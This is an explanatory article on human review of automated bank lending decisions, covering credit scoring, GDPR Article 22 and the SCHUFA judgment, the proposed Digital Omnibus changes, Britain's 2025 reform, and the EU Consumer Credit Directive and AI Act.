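# Human review of automated bank decisions at the customer's request

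## What is review on request, and how does it differ from review before a decision?

Review on request is a human re-examination of an automated decision that starts only when the affected customer asks for it. It is common in consumer lending, where software can approve or refuse a small loan within minutes and an employee opens the file later if the applicant objects. A bank can also have an employee complete a check before the decision takes effect. In that case the bank looks for mistakes, whereas review on request relies on the customer to suspect a mistake and say so. Three bodies of law are relevant: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), chiefly its Article 22; the EU's consumer credit and AI laws; and the US rules on what a lender must tell a borrower it turns down.

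### One loan application, step by step

Suppose an applicant goes online to ask a bank for £6,000 to replace her car, and starts by filling in a form. Barclays, in *What is credit scoring?*, names age, job and existing financial commitments among the details it takes from the application. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) lists typical items in the United States as length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income. It is a chapter of a card lending manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, wrote for its examiners, and its text still dates from 2007. A person could already step in at this stage, by asking for a payslip and comparing it with the income she entered.

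The bank's software then fetches her record from one or more credit bureaus, companies that collect data on how people repay (British banks call them credit reference agencies). According to Lloyds Bank's guide *Credit scoring*, the record includes electoral register data, which helps confirm identity and address; court judgments and insolvencies; earlier applications for credit; current debts; and whether repayments arrived on time. If she already has accounts with the bank, the software adds their history. An employee could now show her the record and ask whether it is right. In a fully automated process nobody does, so if the record contains a stranger's debt, she will find out only after the decision, if at all.

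From all this the software computes a credit score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay. In a simple scorecard, every answer earns points. If our applicant gets 70 for eight years with one employer, 40 for renting, 110 for her income and 360 for her bureau record, her score is 580. The points are based on the bank's experience with earlier customers. According to the FDIC, a modeller gathers a sample, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 refused applications, and looks for the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad. For ordinary borrowers, an account that is 90 days late usually counts as bad. Refused applicants never got a loan to repay or default on, so the modeller has to assume how they would have behaved, which lenders call reject inference. On its own the score only ranks people, so lenders turn the ranking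 into odds by checking how past borrowers at each score turned out.

Next the software compares 580 with the cut-off, the score below which the lender's system refuses an application, say 600. A lender chooses the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the losses that come with them. Suppose a repaid loan earns £300 and a defaulted one loses £3,000. The lender then breaks even at ten good borrowers for each bad one, so it sets the cut-off at the score where past customers repaid at that rate. Just below that score, there may be nine good borrowers for each bad one. Ninety of every hundred applicants there would repay, but the bank refuses all hundred because it would earn £27,000 on the repaid loans and lose £30,000 on the defaults.

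A "wrong refusal" can mean the refusal of someone the lender should have accepted under its own policy on correct facts, or the refusal of someone who would have repaid. A reviewer with the right documents can establish the first. Nobody can establish the second for a single person, although it may be true of most people refused near the cut-off. Bank of Scotland tells customers that a refusal reflects the payment problems of past applicants in similar circumstances, and does not mean the bank sees them as bad payers. The opposite mistake is a wrong approval, in which the lender gives credit to someone it should have refused, for example because she cannot afford it.

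A sufficient score does not guarantee a loan, because lenders also apply policy rules. For example, the British bank first direct says in *Credit scoring* that it may decline an applicant for having managed credit products poorly in the past. Ulster Bank likewise separates applicants who miss its "acceptance pass mark" from those who do not meet a lending policy.

Some lenders have a person review certain applications after they are scored and before a decision is made. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) describes ranges of scores in which the system approves or declines by itself; applicants outside those ranges may go to an employee. LeasePlan, a vehicle-leasing firm, sends its underwriters (the staff who judge whether to take on a credit risk) every proposal that its scorecard neither approves nor declines. According to the manual for Oracle's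 lending software, an underwriter handling such a case checks the applicant's details and the bureau data, recalculates debt against income, and changes the application's status by hand. If our bank had reserved scores from 570 to 610 for its staff, an underwriter would have reviewed the application of the woman who scored 580. Lenders call an approval below the cut-off a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override.

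Our bank has no such band, so she gets a refusal on her screen. The bank first direct says it gives refused applicants the principal reason unless the law forbids it, and that reason may be no more than a failed credit score. It also tells customers they have a right to a review by a member of staff when no employee took part in the decision. Open Provenance, a demonstration site, shows a sample message with a "Request human review" button. Lloyds Bank asks for a signed letter with the grounds of appeal. A review on request is the last point at which a person can step in, and by then she has been without the loan since the evening she applied.

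The Greek news site Newmoney.gr reports a refusal of this sort. A man who applied to buy a motorbike in instalments was refused almost immediately, and bank employees told him that an algorithmic system had assessed his application. He was puzzled because he said he had no overdue debts, but the refusal was not necessarily wrong in either sense, since lenders also consider income and existing obligations.

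### Prior review, review on request and sample review

Review on request takes place after a decision, and only if the customer asks for it. In prior review, a person must finish checking a decision before it takes effect, as LeasePlan's underwriters do. Banks can also carry out sample review, in which they re-check finished decisions that they select themselves, whether or not anyone has complained.

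| | Prior review | Review on request | Sample review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The bank, through its rules on which cases go to staff | The customer | The bank, by drawing finished cases |
| Which decisions it reaches | Whatever the rules single out, from a narrow score band to every application | Decisions that a customer dislikes and contests | Any, including approvals and refusals that nobody contested |
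| What it costs the bank | Staff time on every selected case, and a slower answer | Staff time on contested cases | Staff time on as many cases as the bank cares to draw |
| Does the customer bear an error in the meantime? | No, though she waits for an answer | Yes, until the review ends, and for good if she never asks | Yes, until the bank finds her case and reopens it |

The last row gives the argument for prior review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls the period before an output takes effect the "critical window", because a person can still prevent the harm. But prior review protects only the people whose cases go through it. A bank that sends a middle band of applications to underwriters can truthfully say it has careful staff, even though software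 alone decides the case of an applicant far below the band. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal paper on decisions made in several stages, includes this kind of selective automation among the complications it describes.

The best recent glimpse of how often banks leave people out of decisions comes from *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary by the European Central Bank (ECB) of meetings with 13 banks. These banks reported that AI models support human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans, which they automate "sometimes" according to one slide and "often" according to another. The ECB also found that banks differ in what they mean by the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to take part in an automated process. In some cases that person only explains the credit decision to customers who ask. This falls short even of review on request, since an employee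 can explain a refusal without re-examining it. The banks were describing their own practices, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising from so small a sample.

Sample review can reveal patterns across decisions. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) argue from Australian administrative law that appeals allow the review of individual decisions but may miss a system-wide flaw, such as a discriminatory bias, and that audits may suit that task better. They mean audits by outsiders, but a bank can look for the same patterns in its own sample, provided that it draws the sample from refusals nobody contested.

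### Four ways for a decision to go wrong

Wrong data are the simplest source of error, and they can occur even when nobody has lied or made a typing mistake. The FDIC notes that some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the bureaus, and that a scoring model may then use the customer's highest balance in place of the limit. A woman who owes £1,000 on a card with a £4,000 limit is using 25 per cent of her credit. If the limit is missing and her highest balance was £1,250, the software calculates that she is using 80 per cent, and her score can drop.

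In other cases every entry is accurate, but relevant circumstances are missing. For example, an applicant may have missed two payments during a hospital stay and since gone back to her old job. The missed payments are on file, but the form has no question about the hospital stay. According to earlier work cited in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a decision may be incorrect because its data are "faulty or incomplete", and an appeal can correct it.

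A faulty model can give wrong results even when the data are complete and accurate. The FDIC names formula errors, biased samples and badly chosen variables as causes. For example, a lender might build its scorecard on data from salaried employees and then apply it to freelancers. The scorecard would deduct 60 points for irregular income, even though the lender's freelance customers repay as reliably as everyone else. A model can also understate risk, which worries the FDIC more because the bank then makes loans it would have refused on an accurate estimate.

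A faulty policy can lead to a bad decision even when the model is sound. Suppose that after a wave of fraud a bank decides to refuse anyone who has moved house in the past six months. A nurse who moved for a new job scores 690, above the cut-off of 600, but the bank still refuses her. The refusal follows the bank's policy, so it is wrong only in the sense that she would have repaid.

The remedy depends on the source of the problem. Once the bureau restores the missing credit limit, the software can score the woman again and approve her. The hospital patient needs an employee with authority to depart from the score, which the FDIC calls an informational override. An employee who reopens the freelancer's or the nurse's file finds nothing to correct, because the bank would have to change the scorecard or the rule for everybody. Lloyds Bank tells refused customers that it is unlikely to change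 a decision without new information, but may reconsider if they give evidence that its details are "incorrect or incomplete". That covers wrong data and missing circumstances, but an applicant whose problem is the model or the policy has no new information to send.

### Price, limit, block and closure

Refusal is the clearest example of an automated decision that banks make about customers. Lenders also use scores to set the price of credit, so an applicant with a middling score gets the loan at a higher rate. A card issuer often sets the first credit limit from the applicant's bureau score and income. It may later raise or lower the limit based on a behaviour score, which software computes from payments, card use and arrears on the account.

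Fraud controls affect existing customers. first direct warns that it may decide automatically that someone poses a fraud or money-laundering risk, for instance because her behaviour resembles that of known fraudsters. It may then stop providing existing services, which can mean a blocked payment or a closed account. Fraud prevention agencies keep a record of the risk for up to six years, and other firms may refuse her services, credit or a job because of it. All the banks in the ECB's workshops that used AI for fraud detection kept some human involvement, but at some this was oversight after the event, for example when a client complained. For a customer whose account is blocked, oversight prompted by her complaint is a form of review on request.

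### Why banks put the person last

The main reason for using review on request is staff time. Approved applicants don't ask for a review, and refused applicants may find it easier to try another lender. The bank's workload therefore depends on the take-up rate, the share of people entitled to a review who ask for one. Suppose that a bank receives 10,000 applications, refuses 3,000 of them, and needs half an hour of an employee's time to review each file. Reviewing every refusal before it is issued takes 1,500 hours. If one in twenty refused applicants asks for a review, review on request takes 75 hours. The gap in hours stays wide at any low take-up rate, though this comparison doesn't cover how many errors each method finds.

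Speed also matters. In *50,000 Monthly Accounts with Automated Credit Approvals*, FICO claims that GXS Bank, which uses its lending software, approves loans in under three minutes and processes 90 per cent of cases without staff. It says another customer for the software, Trust Bank, has halved its manual reviews. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and they don't include how many people were wrongly refused.

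A wrong approval shows up in the bank's accounts as a loss, but a wrong refusal costs it only a little interest that it never sees, so the bank has little financial reason to pay someone to look for wrong refusals. Banks do have people review some decisions before they are made. In the ECB's workshops, these were riskier and larger applications, more complex products and decisions with greater impact. The EDPS (2026) also wants oversight in proportion to risk, but it means the risk to individuals and society. A £500 loan is a small exposure for any bank, but its refusal may matter a good deal more to someone who needs the money to get her car through its inspection.

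## What can a refused customer demand under European data protection law?

In the European Union, a customer whom software alone has turned down can usually require the bank to have a person review the decision, hear her side, and deal with her objection. These rights come from Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The same article restricts when a bank may leave such decisions to software, even if nobody complains. Neither the rights nor the restriction applies if the bank has a person take part before the decision is made.

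### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives everyone the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similarly significant degree. Credit scoring counts as this kind of processing because it uses personal data to predict how someone will behave. A loan refusal is also significant enough, since Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The recital doesn't mention higher interest rates or lower card limits, so a customer who complains about either would have to argue that the effect on them was serious enough.

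In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit bureau involved, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22(1) of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. A bank can breach it even if no customer objects. The bank therefore has to establish that it may automate a decision before it does so.

Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions:

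- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the customer and a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards for the people affected.
- The customer has given her explicit consent.

Lenders can rely on the contract exception only if the automated decision is "necessary". Bank employees decided on loans for centuries without software, so on a strict reading no automated refusal is ever necessary. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018, took a middle position in its guidelines on automated decisions. It considered automation unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, but accepted that a large volume of cases can make routine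 human involvement impractical. A bank with 10,000 online applications a month can use that argument more easily than a local savings bank with fifty a week. Relying on consent is also difficult, because the GDPR requires the customer to give it freely, which is doubtful if the bank offers no other way to apply.

When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires it to give the customer at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Human intervention means that a person at the bank must look at the decision when asked. The right to express a view matters most to someone like the applicant whose hospital stay the form did not ask about. Under Article 12, the bank must handle these requests free of charge and normally has a month to answer.

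Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives refused customers few rights. It does not require the bank to suspend the refusal during the review or to give reasons for the review's outcome. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, but Article 22(3) does not. The Court of Justice nevertheless derived a right to an explanation from the GDPR's rules on access in its 2025 judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and German authorities have fined lenders that failed to explain their refusals.

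Paragraph 3 does not apply directly to the exception based on national law. The authorising law must provide the safeguards, and the Court of Justice of the EU held that these must include the same three rights, along with sound statistical methods and measures to correct inaccurate data.

Paragraph 4 bars solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A bank would therefore normally need a customer's explicit consent before its software could take her hospital stay into account. Paragraph 4 does not apply when an employee reads her letter about the stay during a review she requested, because the new decision is no longer solely automated, but the GDPR's general rules on health data still apply to the letter.

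Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies before a decision is made and protects every applicant, including those who would never complain, while Article 22(3) applies only after a decision and only to customers who come forward. Once a bank has a valid exception, paragraph 1 no longer affects its individual refusals. If 150 of 3,000 refused applicants then ask for human intervention, the bank may lawfully leave the other 2,850 refusals unreviewed.

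### A score can be a decision: the SCHUFA judgment

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau. It is then unclear whether the lender or the bureau made the decision, and the customer needs to know because she can demand a review only from the firm that made it.

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells scores predicting how people will behave, such as whether they will repay a loan. A lender refused credit to a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection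 commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score can itself be an automated decision when somebody else refuses the loan.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22(1) of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court held that a calculated probability of repayment can be a "decision", since the GDPR uses the word broadly and recital 71 extends it to measures that affect a person. Nobody disputed that the credit bureau SCHUFA computed the score automatically. The Court considered the effect on applicants significant because the referring court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The prohibition on automated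 decisions therefore applies to the bureau that calculates the score.

The Court also had a practical reason to reject SCHUFA's argument that the score was only a preparatory step and the bank the only decision-maker. Under that argument, the customer could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which generally does not know how the bureau arrived at the score. The bureau, which does know, would have had no duty to her under Article 22.

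The bureau's legal position therefore depends on how its clients use its scores. The same score could be a prohibited decision when it goes to one bank and ordinary information when it goes to another. The judgment contains no threshold for "strongly", only the finding about "almost all cases". If 1,000 applicants fall below a certain score, a bank that refuses 980 of them resembles the banks the Wiesbaden court described, whereas one that refuses 600 probably doesn't. Even 980 refusals would not prove strong reliance on the score, because people with poor scores often have other problems, such as low income, and a careful underwriter who never saw the score might have refused most of them too. The Court did not have to address this because it took strong reliance as established.

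The table sets out who owes a review on request in four arrangements, assuming that one of the exceptions allows the automation at all.

| How the refusal comes about | What falls under Article 22 | Who owes the customer a review |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's software refuses on the bank's own scorecard | The bank's refusal | The bank |
| The bank's software refuses because the bureau's score is too low | The bureau's score and, most likely, the bank's refusal | The bureau and, most likely, the bank |
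| A bank employee signs the refusals but follows the bureau's score in almost all cases | The bureau's score, and the bank's refusal if the employee has no real influence on it | The bureau, and perhaps the bank |
| A bank employee weighs the bureau's score with other evidence and often departs from it | Neither | Nobody, under Article 22 |

The entry for the bank in the second arrangement is tentative because the Court only assumed, for the sake of argument, that the lender's own act might fall under Article 22. But recital 71 gives a refusal issued by software without any employee's involvement as an example of a solely automated decision, and nothing in the judgment relieves the bank of its duties.

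The case of the woman in the previous section who scored 580 shows a limit of the ruling. The bureau supplied only her record, and her bank calculated the score with its own scorecard. If she had applied in Frankfurt instead of Britain, she would have had to take her request to the bank rather than the bureau. She could still have asked the bureau to correct her record.

Where the credit bureau and the bank both owe a review, neither can do everything the customer needs. The bureau's reviewer can restore a missing credit limit and have the score recalculated, but cannot lend her money. The bank's reviewer can approve the loan but may be unable to tell why the score was low. A customer with an error in her bureau data might therefore have to go to the bureau first and then return to the bank, and the judgment does not oblige the bank to reopen its refusal when it receives a corrected score.

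It is also uncertain which exception a bureau can use. The contract exception covers a contract between the customer and "a data controller", which is loose enough for a bureau to argue that its score is necessary for her contract with the bank. The Court of Justice of the EU did not discuss this. The Wiesbaden court had asked about the exception for national law, because a German statute sets conditions for scoring. It had doubts because the statute regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The Court of Justice left it to the Wiesbaden court to examine the statute, and made clear that such a law must also respect the GDPR's general principles on lawful and accurate processing.

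### How a bank can leave Article 22

Article 22 covers only decisions made without human involvement. If a bank has an employee properly review each case before deciding, its customers lose the right to contest the decision under paragraph 3. First direct's staff review, for example, covers only decisions in which no employee took part.

When a bank sends borderline cases to its underwriters, this means that the right to a review goes to the applicants who are less likely to succeed with it. In the earlier example, staff handle scores from 570 to 610. If an underwriter refuses an applicant with a score of 580, she cannot invoke Article 22. An applicant with a score of 540, whom the software refuses instantly, can demand that a person look at the decision.

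This outcome can be defended because the applicant with a score of 580 has already had the human review that the other applicant must request, and had it in time to prevent a wrong refusal. But the underwriter may have read only her form and credit bureau record. A prior review need not let her add facts or challenge the conclusion, as Article 22(3) would have. She can still use the GDPR to see her data and have mistakes corrected. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive also includes a right to human intervention, which can apply even when only part of the assessment was automated.

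The larger danger is a review that exists only on paper. Few banks would spend 1,500 hours to review 3,000 refusals properly before issuing them, just to avoid 75 hours of reviews on request. But an employee who opens each refusal, glances at the score for 30 seconds and clicks "confirm" would get through all 3,000 in 25 hours. If the law accepted this as human involvement, the bank would save two thirds of those 75 hours and would no longer have to give any customer a review on request.

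Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still solely automated if employees routinely apply the software's output without any actual influence on the result. For the involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also wanted organisations to record, in their prior risk assessment, how far people take part and at what stage. When a customer requests a review, the reviewer must likewise have the power to change the outcome and should assess everything relevant, including what the customer has added.

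By this standard, an employee who only clicks "confirm" does not count, and neither does a "human in the loop" who only explains decisions, as at some banks in the ECB's workshops. An underwriter would count if he can see the payslips, is allowed to override the score and sometimes does so.

A customer sees only the refusal, so it is hard to prove whether a particular bank's employees assess each case themselves or simply follow the score. A regulator can ask how long staff spent on each file or how often they departed from the score. Few departures would not be conclusive, because staff may have good reasons to agree with a good scorecard. The SCHUFA judgment helps a little where the bank uses a bureau's score. If the bank's employees follow that score almost every time, the bureau remains bound by Article 22 even when the bank successfully argues that its own decision was human.

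### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate legislation, reproduces the proposed wording. It would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a sentence saying that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases that are now exceptions. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

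The clause about other means matters most to lenders because it rules out the strict reading, under which a bank may not automate a decision that an employee could make. The Commission left the three safeguards in paragraph 3 unchanged. This created a drafting error, because paragraph 3 still refers to points in a paragraph 2 that would no longer exist.

The Commission justified the change on grounds of legal certainty. The argument has some force, because under the strict reading much of today's online lending would be unlawful unless customers consented or a law authorised it, and banks cannot easily tell how strict a regulator will be. Germany supported the clarification, arguing in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a collection of comments from March, that the possibility of a human decision should not prevent a controller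 from using an automated one. It also said that a joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS contains the same recommendation, which would be notable because the two bodies do not usually favour loosening the GDPR.

The first objection to the proposal is that a lender could call almost any automated refusal necessary for its contracts, because it would no longer matter that an employee could have decided. The Commission's recitals do say that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one, but this doesn't compare automated solutions with a human decision. Germany's version of this condition omitted the word "automated", so a regulator could perhaps still ask whether a human decision would have worked as well.

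The change from a right to a permission also worried critics. In *The Digital Omnibus*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, counts Article 22 among the "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making" and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. The new wording alone may change little, since the Court of Justice already treats the right as a prohibition with exceptions, and a rule that allows automation "only where" certain conditions hold has the same structure. But a court might read the exceptions more broadly if legislators had deliberately removed the right.

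For a few months, the governments seemed to have dropped the idea. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone from the Council's text. Consistent with this, Germany asked in its comments for the clarification to be added to the recitals.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft dated 21 May, contains a new Article 22 that restores the phrase "right not to be subject" and places the three exceptions directly after it. The draft also corrects the earlier faulty reference by repeating the safeguards in full, including human intervention. Yet its recital 38 still states that a controller may make a decision solely by automated processing even if a human could make it. Recitals do not bind in the way articles do, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Under this draft, a bank would get most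 of what the Commission had proposed for it, in wording closer to the original.

The negotiations continued after that. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate for talks with the Parliament, was on the agenda of the member states' ambassadors for 26 June. The governments reached agreement on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, highlights the definition of personal data, which the Council kept, and the rules on cookies. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers much the same topics and adds research and incident reporting. Neither summary discusses Article 22, so it is unclear whether the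 May wording is the Council's final one.

The Council's position is not yet law. The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, and the Parliament had not settled its own position in late October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, relaying an account by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser rules, while centre-left members want to keep the present ones. Until the three institutions agree, refused customers in the EU keep their existing rights under Article 22.

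The same package also deals with customers' right to see their data, which they may need to use before they can ask for a useful review. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank could have tried to use this against a refused applicant who wants her file to win the loan. In its drafts, the Council of the EU replaced this wording with a test of "abusive intention", which the controller has to demonstrate. This is much better for the applicant, who intends no harm to the bank by looking for a mistake.

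### Britain has already changed the rule

After Brexit, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

The new articles drop the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with significant effects. A British bank may now base such decisions on most of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests, and no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract or that the customer consented. Strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Britain has gone further than the Commission's proposal, which would have kept the list of exceptions and made one of them easier to meet.

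The safeguards, by contrast, have become slightly broader. They apply to every significant decision that is solely automated, whichever legal ground the bank uses. The bank must give the customer information about the decision and let her make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The EU's paragraph 3 does not list the duty to inform her.

The Act also defines when a decision is solely automated, which the EU has left to regulators. A decision qualifies if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers may specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. That could remove some uncertainty for banks, but it would also allow a government to declare a fairly light check sufficient, and the customers concerned would then lose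 their right to a review.

British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice delivered it after the Brexit transition period ended. A British customer whose bank relied on a credit bureau's score can therefore be less sure than a German customer that the bureau owes her a review, so it is safer for her to ask the bank.

The reform makes little immediate difference to the woman who was refused £6,000 for her car. She can still ask her bank to have an employee review the application, and the bank must do so. If she doesn't ask, she has less protection than an applicant in the EU, where a regulator can at least question whether the bank was allowed to let software make the decision.

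## What do the EU's consumer credit and AI laws add?

If an underwriter has properly considered and refused an application, the applicant cannot use Article 22 of the GDPR. For most consumer loans, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive lets her ask the lender for a review whenever automated processing was involved in assessing her, under national laws that apply from 20 November 2026. The AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI but gives her less protection. Its rules on human oversight bind the companies that build and use the software, and the main right it gives customers is to an explanation. Neither law requires a person to check a refusal before the bank sends it.

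### What Article 18 gives a borrower

The right to a review is in Article 18(8) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive. It applies if the assessment of the consumer's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". She can then obtain "human intervention" from the lender. The GDPR uses the same term, but the directive defines what it consists of:

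- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision;
- the chance to express her own point of view to the lender;
- a review, at her request, of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation depends on case law. The directive makes it part of the right to human intervention and requires the explanation to cover the effect on the decision. The woman who scored 580 could ask how the software calculated her score and how the score affected her application. She might learn, for example, that her score sent her file to an underwriter, whereas a higher one would have brought immediate approval.

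Article 18(3) of the directive complicates the right to express a view, because it bars lenders from using sensitive data, including health data, in the assessment. The applicant who missed two payments during a hospital stay would naturally mention her illness, but a cautious lender may conclude that its reviewer has to ignore it, since the review covers the same assessment. The directive does not settle whether customers may bring up such facts themselves. Payslips showing that she is back in her old job would be safer to send, because paragraph 3 expressly allows evidence of income.

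The review also covers the decision, so once a credit bureau has corrected a customer's record, she can send the lender the new version and ask for another review of the refusal.

The better reading of Article 18 is that a lender must carry out a review when the customer requests one. The third point of paragraph 8 lets her only "request" a review, whereas the first lets her "request and obtain" an explanation, so a lender might argue that it need not act on her request. But the opening words of the paragraph entitle her to "request and obtain" human intervention, which includes the review, and paragraph 9 calls this a "right to human assessment". Article 18 still leaves lenders a good deal of freedom. It sets no deadline for the review, does not suspend the refusal in the meantime, and allows the employee who refused her to review the case.

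### "Involves" instead of "solely"

The right to a review under Article 18(8) of the directive does not depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. The applicant with a score of 580, whom an underwriter refused, can therefore also ask for a review, without having to show that the underwriter merely followed the score.

The directive also removes much of the incentive for sham human involvement. In the earlier example, the bank avoided 75 hours of reviews by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Under the directive it has to do those reviews anyway, so the clicking just adds 25 hours of work. The bank might still want the clicks because, if a regulator accepted them as human involvement, it would no longer need one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR.

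Read literally, "involves" in Article 18(8) covers almost every modern loan. An adviser at a small savings bank may decide after an hour's conversation, but she still uses software to fetch the credit record and compare the applicant's debts with his income. A lender could argue that such minor help should not trigger the right. Article 18(9) gives this argument some support. It requires lenders to tell refused customers about automated processing, and about their right to human assessment, if the assessment "is based on" such processing. But paragraph 8 uses the broader word and contains its own duty to inform consumers of the right. Courts will have to decide how much automation is needed to trigger it.

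Article 18(8) also lacks the GDPR's condition that the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. An applicant who gets €4,000 instead of the €6,000 she asked for, or the full sum at a high rate, can therefore ask for an explanation and a review of the assessment behind the offer. This may not help her much if she objects only to the interest rate, because the lender has to review its "decision on the granting of the credit" and the paragraph does not mention interest. Article 13 of the EU directive at least requires lenders to tell customers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing.

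In some cases the GDPR reaches further than the directive. Article 18 of the directive is about creditworthiness, so it may not cover the nurse whom the bank refused for having recently moved house if the bank adopted that rule to stop fraud. She can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, since software alone refused her. Article 18 also requires an assessment before the lender signs an agreement or significantly increases the credit, but not before it cuts an existing card limit. Only the lender owes the review under Article 18(8), so a credit bureau that is answerable under the SCHUFA judgment has no duty to provide one.

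### Duties that do not wait for a request

Other parts of Article 18 of the directive can help customers who never complain. Lenders must assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other circumstances, and must verify it appropriately. They may not base the assessment only on credit history. A lender that refuses everyone with a late payment on record, without considering income, would probably break this rule.

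These duties are mainly meant to prevent irresponsible lending, which limits their use against wrong refusals. The lender must carry out the assessment before it concludes a credit agreement, so a lender that refuses credit could argue that it was free to stop early because there was no agreement to conclude. The customer could reply that paragraph 9 covers rejected applications and presupposes that the lender assessed them.

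The directive treats wrong approvals more strictly than wrong refusals, which can stand for as long as the customer does not object. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, so a reviewer cannot reverse a refusal out of sympathy. Once the agreement exists, the lender may not cancel it or change it to her detriment because it assessed her incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. Banks therefore have a good reason to check doubtful approvals beforehand.

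### Which loans, and in which countries

The directive covers consumer credit of up to €100,000, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Consumer credits* (2023). This now includes loans under €200 and buy-now-pay-later products. The directive would cover the car loan in our example, but it does not cover loans to buy or keep land or a building, so a refused mortgage applicant cannot use Article 18(8). Member states may also exempt deferred debit cards, for which the bank collects payment some time after the purchase.

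The GDPR applies directly, but member states must turn a directive into national law. They had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026. A customer in Frankfurt, for example, will therefore claim her review under German law.

Customers are in a weaker position if their member state has not passed the law implementing the directive in time. Under settled EU case law, an individual cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company such as a bank. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a customer may be able to claim damages from the state, but neither is a practical way to get a refused loan reconsidered. Customers refused by software alone can rely on the GDPR instead, but the applicant with the underwriter cannot.

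### Credit scoring as a high-risk use

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties according to how risky an AI system's use is. Point 5(b) of its list of high-risk uses in Annex III, quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, covers systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud. The law firm William Fry reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a credit-scoring system is high-risk whatever other functions it has.

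Glacis, a commercial guide to the Act, adds that the classification does not depend on the technology, but this holds only for software that counts as an AI system. An AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, according to the definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended text. A machine-learning model does this. A rule that refuses anyone who has moved in the past six months hardly does, because a person wrote it and the software only applies it. A traditional scorecard is harder to place because its points come from data on past borrowers, but once a modeller has fixed them, the software only adds them up.

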